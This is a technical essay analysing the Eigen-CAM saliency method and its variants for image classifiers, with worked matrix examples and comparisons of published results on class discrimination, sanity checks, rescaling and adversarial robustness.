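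When an image contains several objects, the first map may show all of them or mainly one, depending on how similar their features are. Suppose a dog and a cat cover equally many patches, with rows a and b of equal length, and the background is zero. Without centring, v1 points along a + b and the second singular vector v2 along a − b. The first map shows both animals equally brightly, and the second gives them opposite signs. If c is the cosine of the angle between a and b, the first component captures (1 + c)/2 of the total squared activation. This is nearly everything when the animals have similar features, because c is then close to 1. If two objects have no features in common, c is 0 and the two components capture equal shares, so a slight difference in size or activation strength determines which object the first map shows.

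The opening figure of *Eigen-CAM* shows such a division. For each of two photographs, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin display the maps of the first and second components and describe them as support for different categories. They present this as evidence that the method can explain several objects in one image. But the method's formula uses only the first component, so a user who follows it may miss an object that the layer represents clearly.

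*GFR-CAM* (Safavigerdini, Yaghooti et al., 2025) calls this limitation "explanatory tunnel vision". It argues that later principal components often contain noise and proposes extracting components by Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation instead. This procedure finds the strongest direction, subtracts every patch's projection onto it, and then finds the strongest direction in what remains.

The method is used in its linear version, which is a standard way to compute singular vectors. Once the part of every row along v1 is removed, the strongest remaining direction is v2, by definition. The method and Eigen-CAM must therefore give the same components, apart from their signs, when applied to the same matrix.

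Safavigerdini and colleagues nevertheless report different results for Eigen-CAM and their own method. They showed a Swin Transformer only the region that each map highlighted and measured how much its confidence fell. For the second component, the average drop was 91.3% with Eigen-CAM and 80.4% with their method. For the third, it was 94.2% and 87.2%. Since the orthogonalisation can't explain the gap, the cause is probably a difference in centring, sign or some other processing step. A large drop also doesn't show that a component is noise. If the second component highlights the cat in a picture that the network classifies as "dog", keeping only the cat should reduce the confidence in "dog".

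The choice of layer matters too. In an early layer, the strongest pattern may be a striped shirt or a patch of gravel. Wei and colleagues saw the beginning of this effect just one layer before the last, where the map had finer outlines but also included objects of other kinds. Keeping only the regions that both layers marked raised their score on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 46.9% to 48.5%. Collins and colleagues also found clear differences between the blocks of VGG-19, and deeper features matched objects and their parts better.

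### Outlier tokens in vision transformers

In many vision transformers, a few tokens have much larger values than the rest. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large DINOv2 model had norms (the square root of the sum of squared values) roughly ten times as large as those of the others. These outliers were mostly on background patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

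Because lengths are squared, a token ten times as long as another counts a hundred times as much. Among 100 tokens, two outliers of length 10 contribute 200 to the sum of squares and 98 ordinary tokens of length 1 contribute 98, so the outliers make up about two thirds of the total. If the outliers also point in similar directions, v1 will point close to that direction, and the map will consist of a few bright dots in the sky or on a wall.

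Such a dot contains little information about the patch beneath it. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information they contained. The classifiers could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. They could identify the type of aircraft in the whole picture 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% of the time from an outlier. The researchers concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

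The outliers disappear from the patches when the model is trained with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Registers greatly improved LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch features, on two of the three model families tested. With DINOv2, its score on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, while with OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST resembles Eigen-CAM in that both can work from AAᵀ, the matrix of dot products between patch features.

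*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids the expense of retraining a large model. It traces the outliers to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations while the model runs. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) extends the question to other architectures. It defines outliers as the 2% of each model's tokens with the largest norms, so every model has some, and their number can't show whether a model has the problem. The paper therefore also compares how similar the outliers and the remaining tokens are.

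How much this affects an Eigen-CAM map depends on which layer the activations come from. Layer normalisation rescales each token by its own spread across the channels, which removes most of the difference in length between token vectors. After this step, 2% of the tokens contribute about 2% of the sum of squares. Following pytorch-grad-cam's advice to use the activations of a normalisation layer therefore gives some protection against outliers. The good foreground masks in *DINOv2* also show that outliers don't spoil every principal-component map.

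### Several parts instead of one direction

One can keep more than one component, but singular vectors after the first are hard to interpret separately. They must be perpendicular to v1, so if every entry of v1 is positive, each of them has both positive and negative entries. In the dog-and-cat example, v2 = (−0.45, 0.89). The dog's patch has the row (6, 1), which is the sum of a v1 part, (5.2, 2.6), and a v2 part, (0.8, −1.6). Neither part describes the dog by itself, because the cat value in the v1 part is far too large and the v2 part subtracts most of it.

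Deep Feature Factorization, the method of Collins and colleagues, avoids this cancellation by allowing no negative numbers. It approximates the activations as

A ≈ HW,

where H has k columns, W has k rows, and no entry of either is negative. Each row of W is a pattern of channels, and the matching column of H gives its strength at every position, which one can display as a heatmap. Parts can only add to each other. To find the same part in several images, one stacks their activations before factorizing. In the dog-and-cat example with k = 2, one exact solution uses a pure dog pattern and a pure cat pattern.

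When k = 1 and the activations are non-negative, Deep Feature Factorization gives the uncentred Eigen-CAM map that Bany Muhammad and Yeasin proposed in 2020. In this case, v1 and A v1 can be chosen without negative entries, so the best rank-one approximation of A is also the best one with non-negative H and W. The two methods then differ only in the number of images they use.

As k, the number of parts, increased, the parts became more specific. In photographs of a gymnast, the single part at k = 1 covered most of her body. Setting k to 2 separated her midsection from her limbs, setting it to 3 distinguished her arms from her legs, and setting it to 4 added a part for the beam. The user chooses k, and the best value in the tests was usually between three and five. For k above 1, the results also vary with the random starting values, a problem the singular value decomposition doesn't have.

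Collins and colleagues also tested a single part on PASCAL VOC 2007, again using sets of photographs with a common object. It located 42.9% of the objects, compared with 46.9% for Wei and colleagues' centred component and 29.5% for summed activations in single images. Using the whole set seems to matter more than centring, but the comparison is rough because the three methods used different thresholds.

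*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, describes an experiment that compared principal components, non-negative factorization and k-means clustering as ways of finding concepts in a network. Non-negative factorization gave the most interpretable concepts. Such comparisons usually change the preprocessing as well as the method. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), for example, defines principal component analysis on centred activations and non-negative factorization on activations with any negative values set to zero.

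### Replacing the products with a kernel

Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024), in *KPCA-CAM*, keep a single map but change how it compares patches. The ordinary Eigen-CAM map is the first eigenvector of AAᵀ, whose entries are the products aᵢ·aⱼ between patches. KPCA-CAM replaces each product with a kernel, another function of the two rows, and takes the first eigenvector of the resulting matrix. They tried two kernels:

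- the sigmoid kernel, tanh(γ aᵢ·aⱼ + r), with γ = 0.1;
- the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ|aᵢ − aⱼ|²), with γ = 0.001.

If r is 0, the sigmoid kernel is almost proportional to the ordinary product for small products and levels off at 1 for large ones. With γ = 0.1, a product of 30 gives 0.995. Strong and very strong patches then count about equally, so the map can spread from the most active part of an object to the rest of it.

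The RBF kernel depends only on the distance between two rows. Every patch, even an empty one, has a kernel value of 1 with itself, so activation strength no longer affects the map directly. The equations in *KPCA-CAM* don't include centring, and without it the map favours patches that resemble many others. For the grass-and-bird matrix and γ = 0.001, the map gives the grass and the empty corner almost full brightness and the bird none. Distances between real rows with hundreds of channels are much larger, so this example is weak evidence about typical heatmaps, but it shows that the kernel changes what the map measures.

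Karmani and colleagues justify using kernels by arguing that networks are nonlinear, so a linear combination of channels may miss important structure. This argument is less convincing for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, two of the three networks they tested, because the heads of both combine the last layer's channels linearly.

The comparison of the methods used 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the localisation test, a box enclosed the largest region above 15% of the map's maximum. A separate test blurred the 25% of the image that each map marked as most relevant and measured the change in the network's confidence. A larger fall means the map highlighted regions the prediction depends on.

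| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes, Eigen-CAM | 28.3% | 55.1% | 39.8% |
| Correct boxes, sigmoid kernel | 72.5% | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| Correct boxes, RBF kernel | 63.5% | 64.0% | 58.1% |
| Change in confidence, Eigen-CAM | −54.8 | −44.2 | −33.7 |
| Change in confidence, sigmoid kernel | −55.1 | −44.2 | −32.3 |
| Change in confidence, RBF kernel | −54.4 | −37.6 | −26.9 |

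The sigmoid kernel greatly improves the boxes but hardly affects the blurring test, and the RBF kernel makes the blurring test worse on two networks. Karmani and colleagues observe that Eigen-CAM finds the object but covers too little of it. A broader map helps in drawing a box around the whole object, but it doesn't necessarily rank the most important regions better.

The Eigen-CAM baseline is also surprisingly weak. For VGG-16, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin reported an error rate of 47.7%, so about 52% of their boxes were correct, against 28% here. Karmani and colleagues cite pytorch-grad-cam. If they used its Eigen-CAM code, the arbitrary sign of centred maps may have made some of the baseline's boxes wrong, and part of the improvement may come from avoiding that error.

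## Does an Eigen-CAM map reflect the model's decision?

An Eigen-CAM map shows the strongest pattern in a layer's activations, which the network's head may weight heavily, lightly or not at all. In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, Eigen-CAM keeps one component of the CAM for any class but leaves out the factor that depends on the class, so the two maps can be nearly identical or have nothing in common.

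### One component of a class's map

The singular value decomposition writes A as a sum of components:

A = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Multiplying both sides by w, the class's row of weights in the linear layer, gives the CAM:

CAM = A w = Σₖ σₖ (vₖ·w) uₖ

Each term is a pattern over the image, uₖ, multiplied by the singular value σₖ, which measures how strong the pattern is in the activations, and by vₖ·w, which measures how much the class's logit depends on the pattern. The Eigen-CAM map is σ₁u₁, the first term without its class factor v₁·w. For other kinds of head, the same expansion holds for Grad-CAM before its final ReLU, with the averaged gradients α in place of w.

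Since the patterns are perpendicular and of length one, the squared values of the CAM add up to Σₖ σₖ²(vₖ·w)². The first pattern's share of this total is

σ1² (v1·w)² / Σₖ σₖ² (vₖ·w)².

If the share is 1, the CAM and the Eigen-CAM map are the same apart from scale and sign. If it is 0, the CAM doesn't contain the first pattern.

In the photograph of grass and a bird, suppose the class "bird" has weights (0, 1), so it uses only the bird channel. Its CAM is (0, 0, 2, 0). The uncentred v1 is (1, 0), so v1·w = 0 and the share is zero. The Eigen-CAM map, (3, 3, 0, 0), captures 82% of the squared activation but nothing that contributes to the "bird" score.

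The example with the dog and the cat is less extreme. The weights are (3, −2) for "dog" and (−1, 3) for "cat", and each CAM splits into two components:

| Position | "Dog", first | "Dog", second | "Dog", CAM | "Cat", first | "Cat", second | "Cat", CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (dog) | 10.4 | 5.6 | 16 | 2.6 | −5.6 | −3 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left (cat) | 4 | −14 | −10 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
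| Bottom right | 0.8 | −2.8 | −2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Average | 4.8 | −2.8 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 |

The first component makes up 37% of the squared CAM for "dog" but less than 4% of the one for "cat", the class the network predicts. The bottom row shows what each component adds to the logits. If the head received only the first component, the logits would be 4.8 for "dog" and 1.2 for "cat", so the network would predict "dog". Adding the second component changes the prediction to "cat", but Eigen-CAM discards that component.

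Centring subtracts the average row m from every row of A, leaving the matrix C. The CAM at each position equals m·w, which is the logit, plus the corresponding entry of C w. Every component of C averages to zero across positions, so it makes no net contribution to any class's logit, but it can still describe how the CAM varies across the image. For the bird, the centred first component accounts for exactly half of that variation, but its class factor is −0.38, so the map matches the class when its sign is chosen to make the grass dark.

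### The dispute over class discrimination

The class enters the expansion only through the class factor. Eigen-CAM omits this factor, so it gives the same map for "dog" and "cat" on the same image and is not class-discriminative. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin nevertheless call it "class discriminative", and more so than its rivals, in the abstract of the 2021 journal version. But the method table on PyPI describes it as "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results".

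The 2020 paper supports the library's description. In it, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin define class-discriminative methods as those that find the salient features "responsible for a particular response at the output", and they describe their own procedure as independent of any class score. In 2021 they may have meant something weaker, such as that the map falls on objects rather than background, or that different components sometimes cover different objects, but neither property makes the map depend on a class.

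Later papers mostly agree with the library. *MetaCAM* (2023), which combines the maps of several methods, lists Eigen-CAM as non-discriminative. *CAManim* (2023) reports that Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog in a photograph of a dog and a cat when the target class was cat. The map's ROAD score, which measures how the class's score changes when image regions are removed in the order the map ranks them, was negative. The paper adds that a user could choose a later component instead, but would have to match components to classes by hand, using knowledge of the right answer.

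Treating an Eigen-CAM map as class-specific can cause errors in later steps of a system. *Long Tail Image Generation Through Feature Space Augmentation and Iterated Learning* (2024) defines a map for each image and class, computes it with Eigen-CAM, and uses thresholds to separate "class-specific" from "class-generic" features. But Eigen-CAM's formula returns the same map for every class, so the thresholds separate positions where the first component is strong from positions where it is weak. Background features would be labeled class-specific wherever the first component is strong.

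### When the map matches the predicted class

The best argument for Eigen-CAM is that the missing factor may not matter much for the predicted class. In the extreme case where A has only one component, every class's CAM is a multiple of the Eigen-CAM map, and the predicted class has the largest v1·w. If that value is positive, the predicted class's CAM and the Eigen-CAM map look the same once rescaled.

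Something similar holds when the uncentred first component is merely dominant, because the logit is m·w and m then lies close to the direction of v1. After a ReLU, the first pattern u1 also has no negative values, so its contributions to the average do not cancel. If u1 is positive everywhere, each later pattern must have both positive and negative values to be perpendicular to it, so its contributions partly cancel. A class therefore usually needs weights aligned with v1 to get a high logit, and a class with such weights has a CAM that resembles the Eigen-CAM map. Arrighi and colleagues similarly hold that Eigen-CAM cannot give class-specific explanations but that its maps should match features tied to the predicted class. They also call both Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM heuristics without solid theoretical backing.

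An experiment with watermarked X-rays offers some evidence that an Eigen-CAM map can reflect the model's decision. In *Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rattenberry (2022) assigned random labels to chest X-rays and stamped a watermark on every image with a positive label, so a network could do better than chance on new images only by detecting the watermark. A ResNet-34 trained from scratch reached at least 97.5% validation accuracy in every run. In one run, the intersection over union between Eigen-CAM's bright region and the watermark averaged 0.22 over ten brightness thresholds, compared with 0.19 for Grad-CAM. The watermark was small, so even a well-placed map on a coarse grid could not score close to 1. When only one feature is useful, training can evidently make it strong enough to dominate the activations.

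But in another run, with 98.5% accuracy, Eigen-CAM highlighted the border between the spine and the lung and missed the watermark completely. Each average came from only ten images. Grad-CAM also missed the watermark in that run. Because ResNet-34 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, its Grad-CAM map before the final ReLU is the exact breakdown of the logit by position, yet the bright positions were not over the watermark, the only useful clue. This is probably because each position in the last layer takes in a very large part of the image, so a position over the spine can respond to a watermark elsewhere. The breakdown is exact for positions in the last layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence lies in the pixels directly underneath.

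### What softmax ignores

The defence has a further weakness, since a high logit doesn't by itself make the model predict that class. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

Suppose the grass-and-bird network has two classes, "bird" with weights (1, 1) and "cow" with weights (1, −1), so both give the grass channel the same weight. The channel averages are 1.5 and 0.5, so the logits are 2 and 1, and the probability of "bird" is 0.73. Setting the grass channel to zero lowers both logits by 1.5 and leaves this probability unchanged. Eigen-CAM's first component shows only the grass, but it makes up 82% of the squared size of the CAM for "bird", which is (3, 3, 2, 0), so Eigen-CAM does well by this measure. Subtracting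 the "cow" CAM from the "bird" CAM gives (0, 0, 4, 0), which is nonzero only where the bird is.

The same algebra shows a problem with CAM itself. Adding one fixed vector b to every class's weights shifts all of an image's logits equally, so it changes no probabilities, but it adds A b to every CAM. If b is a large multiple of v1 for some image, all the CAMs for that image look like its Eigen-CAM map. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) starts from this difference between logits and probabilities. It warns that someone can train a model to produce misleading maps without affecting its predictions, and proposes maps based on the differences between logits. It reports that these maps match ordinary Grad-CAM when nobody has manipulated the model.

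Ordinary training limits how much the classes' weights can have in common. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a class's weights is the channel averages multiplied by the class's predicted probability, or by that probability minus 1 if the class is correct. The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes, and plain gradient descent never changes the sum of all the weight rows. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls this sum towards zero. In a network trained this way, if v1 raises the logits of some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it must lower the logits of others.

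So the first component can help explain why the network chose one class over most of the others, but may be useless for explaining its choice between close competitors. For example, ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. A direction that is strong on every dog can separate the breeds from vehicles while adding the same amount to the logits for "collie" and "Groenendael". A map of that direction covers the dog regardless of which breed the network predicts.

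### Replacing the head

Swapping the weights for "dog" and "cat" in the four-position example swaps the logits, so the network outputs "dog" instead of "cat". The Eigen-CAM map stays the same because A hasn't changed. It would also stay the same if the head had random weights or classified the weather instead of the animal.

This is relevant to a well-known test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The paper replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. A map that hardly changes can't help with debugging, since it would look the same for a broken network. Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps didn't, even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

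In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. They then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the real labels. Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected, whereas guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

These tests predate Eigen-CAM, and there seems to be no published randomisation result for it, but part of the result follows from the formula. The map stays identical to the original as long as only the head has random weights. In VGG-16, that is true for the first three steps, which randomise the three fully connected layers one at a time. Later steps randomise the trunk, which will generally change the map. It is hard to predict how quickly the map will change, because a layer with random weights still tends to respond strongly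 where its input is strong. Training on shuffled labels would presumably change the map too, because it changes the trunk.

*Poly-CAM* (2022) ran the same test on its own class-dependent maps with VGG-16. Those maps stopped depending on the class soon after the first classifier layer became random, and lost further features as the randomisation moved down through the trunk. Eigen-CAM maps don't depend on the class, so only randomising the trunk can affect them.

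Other researchers have criticised such tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) questions rejecting methods because their maps remain similar after the top layers are randomised. These criticisms concern how to interpret a measured similarity. They matter less for Eigen-CAM because its computation never uses the head, so randomising the head leaves its maps unchanged on any dataset.

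The implications depend on what the map is for. Adebayo and colleagues argue that users should reject a method if its maps don't reflect something the task requires them to reflect. Someone who wants to know why the network answered "cat" needs a map that depends on the head, but someone who wants to see what the trunk represents strongly doesn't, and may even prefer a map that stays the same when the head is replaced.

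### Rescaling a channel

A change inside the network can also move the map without affecting any prediction. If we multiply the bird channel by 3 and divide every weight applied to it by 3, the channel's average rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the weights for "bird" change from (0, 1) to (0, 1/3), so the logit is still 0.5. The logits for all other classes and images also stay the same.

| | Before | After |
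|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, grass | 18 | 18 |
| Sum of squares, bird | 4 | 36 |
| v1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Eigen-CAM map | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 0 |
| CAM for "bird" | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |

The Eigen-CAM map moves from the grass to the bird, while the CAM is unchanged because the two factors cancel. Grad-CAM is also unchanged, because the gradient falls to a third as the activation triples. Any factor above √4.5 ≈ 2.12 would move the Eigen-CAM map. The map still changes with centring, as the weights in v1 go from (0.92, −0.38) to (0.38, −0.92).

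The rescaling works in many common networks, because tripling the input of a ReLU triples its output:

- In VGG-16, one multiplies the weights and the constant of a filter in the last convolutional layer by 3, and divides the weights that read its channel in the first fully connected layer by 3. The max pooling between them passes the factor on.
- In ResNet-50, each block adds its result to its input, so one has to rescale the channel in all three blocks of the last stage. Batch normalisation would cancel a factor applied to the filter, so the factor goes into the scale and shift that follow the normalisation.
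- In a vision transformer, the normalisation layer that pytorch-grad-cam recommends also has a scale and a shift for each channel, and the attention step reads its output through linear weights. Multiplying the former and dividing the latter leaves every prediction unchanged.

The rescaling argument fails for activations taken just after a smooth function such as EfficientNet's SiLU, because tripling the function's input doesn't triple its output. The scaling factor must also be positive, because a ReLU sets negative inputs to zero.

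Rattenberry lists "implementation invariance" among the requirements for a good explanation method, which means that two models that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Eigen-CAM violates this requirement in all three networks above.

Eigen-CAM maps depend on the balance between a channel's incoming and outgoing weights, which rescaling can change without affecting the predictions. This doesn't prove that the maps of trained networks are arbitrary, because training doesn't set the balance at random. Weight decay, for instance, favours a particular balance by penalising large incoming and outgoing weights. But training sets the balance over the whole dataset and all the classes, so the strongest channels in one image aren't necessarily those that determined its prediction.

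### Two misclassified photographs

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin support their view of the trunk and the head with two photographs that VGG-16 misclassified. The first is the "dogsled" photograph whose map they matched to a collie. VGG-16 ranked "Groenendael" third among the classes for that photograph. For the second, the top three were "stole" (0.153), "kimono" (0.063) and "Windsor tie" (0.055), and they report that Eigen-CAM found the features of a Windsor tie.

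The maps can't support such specific labels. A map that covers a dog fits "collie" and "Groenendael" equally well, since both are dogs. It also fits "dogsled", because pictures of dogsleds usually show dogs, which a network can use as evidence for the sled. Similarly, a map that covers the upper body fits "stole", "kimono" and "tie". In each case, someone who knew what was in the photograph looked at the bright region and supplied the label.

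Another weakness of the second example is that its three probabilities add up to only 0.271, which leaves nearly three quarters for other classes. A head that spreads its probabilities this widely may have received ambiguous features from the trunk. The map would not show this, because rescaling makes a weak pattern as bright as a strong one.

A better test would keep the trunk fixed and train a new linear layer on its features. If the new layer correctly classified held-out images of collies that the original model had misclassified, the features must have contained the information needed to recognise them. The test would also need many misclassified images and a comparison of Eigen-CAM maps with Grad-CAM maps computed for the correct class.

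### Adversarial images

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also ran the DeepFool algorithm on two ImageNet photographs to search for very small changes that would make VGG-16 give a different answer. The Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical, while the maps from Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations, which traces strong activations back to the pixels, changed. The researchers inferred that adversarial noise affects the fully connected layers more than the convolutional layers.

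But the noise can reach the fully connected layers only through the trunk. The attack doesn't change those layers' weights, so the same activations would still give the same logits. Since the prediction changed, the trunk's output must have changed. The fully connected layers may have amplified a small change, but an Eigen-CAM map can't show how large the change was, because it displays only one component of A.

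In the grass-and-bird example, suppose "bird" has the weights (0, 4) and "meadow" has the weights (1, 0). The logits are 2 and 1.5, so the network predicts "bird". If an attack lowers the bird's activation by 30%, from 2 to 1.4, the logit for "bird" also falls to 1.4 and the prediction changes to "meadow". The uncentred Eigen-CAM map is (3, 3, 0, 0) both before and after the attack.

A real layer allows far more such changes. Let E be the change in the activations. If every row of E is perpendicular to v1 and every column is perpendicular to u1, then (A + E)v1 = σ1u1, and u1 and v1 remain a pair of singular vectors. The map stays the same as long as no other singular value overtakes σ1. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, A has 196 × 512 = 100,352 entries, and the changes that meet these conditions form a space of 195 × 511 = 99,645 dimensions. An attack that causes a change with a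 small part outside this space can still escape notice, because that part moves the map only slightly when σ1 is well above σ2. Comparing A directly before and after the attack shows how much the features changed.

The change in the Grad-CAM maps is also ambiguous. If a program explains the top prediction, part of the change arises because the top class is different after the attack. *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (2022) similarly found on VGG-16, two ResNets and Inception-v3 that Grad-CAM's bright region shifted as the perturbation grew. Such shifts are compatible with Selvaraju and colleagues' finding that maps for "dog" and "cat" still mark the right animals after an attack, because their test kept the classes fixed.

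Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025) ran the main later test in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*. They used four networks, 1,000 images from each of five datasets, three kinds of adversarial attack and several kinds of ordinary noise. In their examples, Eigen-CAM maps looked almost the same whether or not the predicted class had changed, while Grad-CAM maps shifted when it did. This agrees with the earlier observation on two images, but Sarkar and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that a map is a doubtful explanation of a prediction if it stays the same when the prediction changes.

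They also gave each method a score. They divided every image into segments, ranked the segments by their average brightness in the map, and measured how similar the rankings were before and after the perturbation. The score is the product of two numbers:

- consistency, the median similarity when the predicted class stayed the same;
- responsiveness, which measures how well the similarity reveals whether the class changed, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect separation.

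Under adversarial attack on ImageNet photographs, Eigen-CAM scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on the four networks, and Grad-CAM between 0.36 and 0.39. Eigen-CAM's low score is puzzling, although it seems at first to fit the visual examples. If its maps hardly change, consistency should be close to 1, which would put responsiveness at about 0.2, much worse than guessing. If responsiveness is at least 0.5, consistency can't be above 0.46, which is low for maps that look almost the same.

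One possible explanation is the arbitrary sign of centred maps. Sarkar and colleagues adapted their code from pytorch-grad-cam. If the sign flips between the original image and the perturbed one, the brightest segments become the darkest and the similarity of the rankings drops sharply, even though the underlying component has hardly changed. The score would then partly measure the software's choice of sign. The visual comparison is more convincing than the score, because the formula implies that the map can stay the same when the prediction changes.

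A faithful map doesn't have to change whenever the prediction changes. If an attack changes the prediction from "collie" to "Groenendael", the evidence for both classes may lie on the same dog, and their CAMs may be bright in the same places. An unchanged map is clearly a failure only when the evidence has moved, for example when the new prediction is based on an object in another part of the image. Scoring a method by whether its map changes with the prediction doesn't distinguish between these cases.

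## What changes when gradients are added?

EigenGradCAM brings the class into the decomposition. It multiplies every activation by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that activation, then takes the first component map of the products. With G for the matrix of gradients and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the matrix to decompose is

P = G ⊙ A

and the map is P v1, where v1 is now the first singular vector of P rather than of A. The method comes from pytorch-grad-cam, whose page on PyPI cites a paper for most of its methods but none for this one. In Hugging Face's *eigen_grad_cam.py*, a copy of the library's code, the whole computation is one line that passes the products to the same projection function as Eigen-CAM. That function centres its input, but the examples below leave P uncentred.

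For the photograph of grass and a bird, suppose the network's head is average pooling followed by one linear layer, with weights (0, 1) for the class "bird". With four positions, the gradient is 0 everywhere in the grass channel and 0.25 everywhere in the bird channel. Multiplying the activations by these gradients leaves only one nonzero value, 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, at the bird. So v1 = (0, 1) and the map is (0, 0, 0.5, 0), which correctly highlights the bird, while Eigen-CAM's map of (3, 3, 0, 0) highlighted the grass.

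Multiplying activations by gradients also removes Eigen-CAM's dependence on the scale of each channel. If a channel's activations are multiplied by a constant and the next layer's weights for that channel are divided by it, the channel's gradients are divided by the same constant, so the product P and the map stay the same.

### Two ways to combine the same products

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement for Grad-CAM, starts from the same matrix P but sums the channels at each position. This gives P1, where 1 is a vector of ones. HiResCAM therefore differs from EigenGradCAM only in weighting the columns of P equally instead of by v1.

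The plain sum has an exact meaning when a single linear layer takes the activations as input, even if the layer has a separate weight for each channel at each position. The gradient of the logit is then the weight itself, so each entry of P is a weight times an activation, which is one of the terms the layer adds up. HiResCAM adds these terms across channels at each position, so its map sums to the logit minus the layer's bias. Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression, where a coefficient describes the model in general and the coefficient times the input's value describes one prediction. With average pooling before the linear layer, HiResCAM equals CAM divided by the number of positions. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for heads with several fully connected layers.

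They also measured how far Grad-CAM departs from these exact contributions, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. The average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across classes and networks. HiResCAM's distance was zero because its map is the quantity they measured against. But when 42 crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. People can evidently prefer the look of the less exact map, which is a reason to be cautious about PyPI's description of EigenGradCAM as looking like Grad-CAM "but cleaner".

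To see what EigenGradCAM leaves out, one can write P as a sum of components, as with A before:

HiResCAM = P1 = Σₖ σₖ (vₖ·1) uₖ

Here vₖ·1 is the sum of the entries of vₖ. EigenGradCAM keeps σ₁u₁ and drops both the later components and the factor v₁·1. The four-position photograph of a dog and a cat, with weights (3, −2) for "dog" and (−1, 3) for "cat", shows the effect:

| Position | "Dog", HiResCAM | "Dog", EigenGradCAM | "Cat", HiResCAM | "Cat", EigenGradCAM |
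|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (dog) | 4 | 4.5 | −0.75 | 0.9 |
| Top right | 1 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Bottom left (cat) | −2.5 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.7 |
| Bottom right | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

EigenGradCAM peaks on the right animal for both classes, so it is class-discriminative here, which matches its description on PyPI. But its maps have no negative values. The cat's corner gets a small positive value in the map for "dog" even though it lowers the "dog" logit by 2.5.

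### Evidence for and against a class

The missing negative values follow from a property of the decomposition. Let S be a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1 or −1, so that PS is P with the signs of some columns flipped. Then

(PS)(PS)ᵀ = P SSᵀ Pᵀ = PPᵀ,

because SSᵀ is the identity. Since u1 and σ1 depend only on PPᵀ, flipping columns changes neither, and the map σ1u1 stays the same apart from its arbitrary sign. HiResCAM does change, since a flipped channel now subtracts what it used to add.

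When a channel's gradient is the same at every position, as with average pooling followed by one linear layer, the channel's column in P is its column in A multiplied by that gradient. Flipping the gradient's sign flips the sign of the column but doesn't change the map. So EigenGradCAM depends on the size of each channel's gradient, but not on whether the channel raises or lowers the class score.

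Suppose the weights for "bird" are (−1, 1), so that grass lowers the score. CAM gives (−3, −3, 2, 0), and removing the negative values leaves only the bird. The rows of P are (−0.75, 0), (−0.75, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0). The sum of squares is 1.125 for the grass column and 0.25 for the bird column, so v1 points along the grass channel and the map is (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0) or its negative. With the positive sign, the heatmap for "bird" highlights the grass, which is the strongest evidence in the picture against a bird.

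Large negative weights should be common, because weight decay pulls the sum of each channel's weights over the classes towards zero.

When the activations are non-negative, flipping the sign of every column of P with a negative gradient gives a matrix without negative entries. The flips don't change the first component map, and the map of such a matrix has only one sign. An uncentred EigenGradCAM map therefore can't show support in one region and opposition in another. It is the Eigen-CAM map of an equivalent network, rescaled so that every channel with a nonzero weight for the class has a weight of the same size. Centring allows both signs in the map but doesn't recover the signs of the gradients, because centring a column and flipping its sign give the same result in either order.

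The problem is most serious for decisions between two classes. A network might have a single output that is positive for "dog" and negative for "cat". To explain "cat", one negates the score, which negates every gradient and turns P into −P. The map stays the same up to its arbitrary sign, whatever head the network has. The same can happen with a two-class softmax. If each channel's two weights add up to zero, one class has the weights w and the other −w, so EigenGradCAM gives both classes the same map up to sign. HiResCAM gives two maps with opposite signs, which show different regions once negative values are removed.

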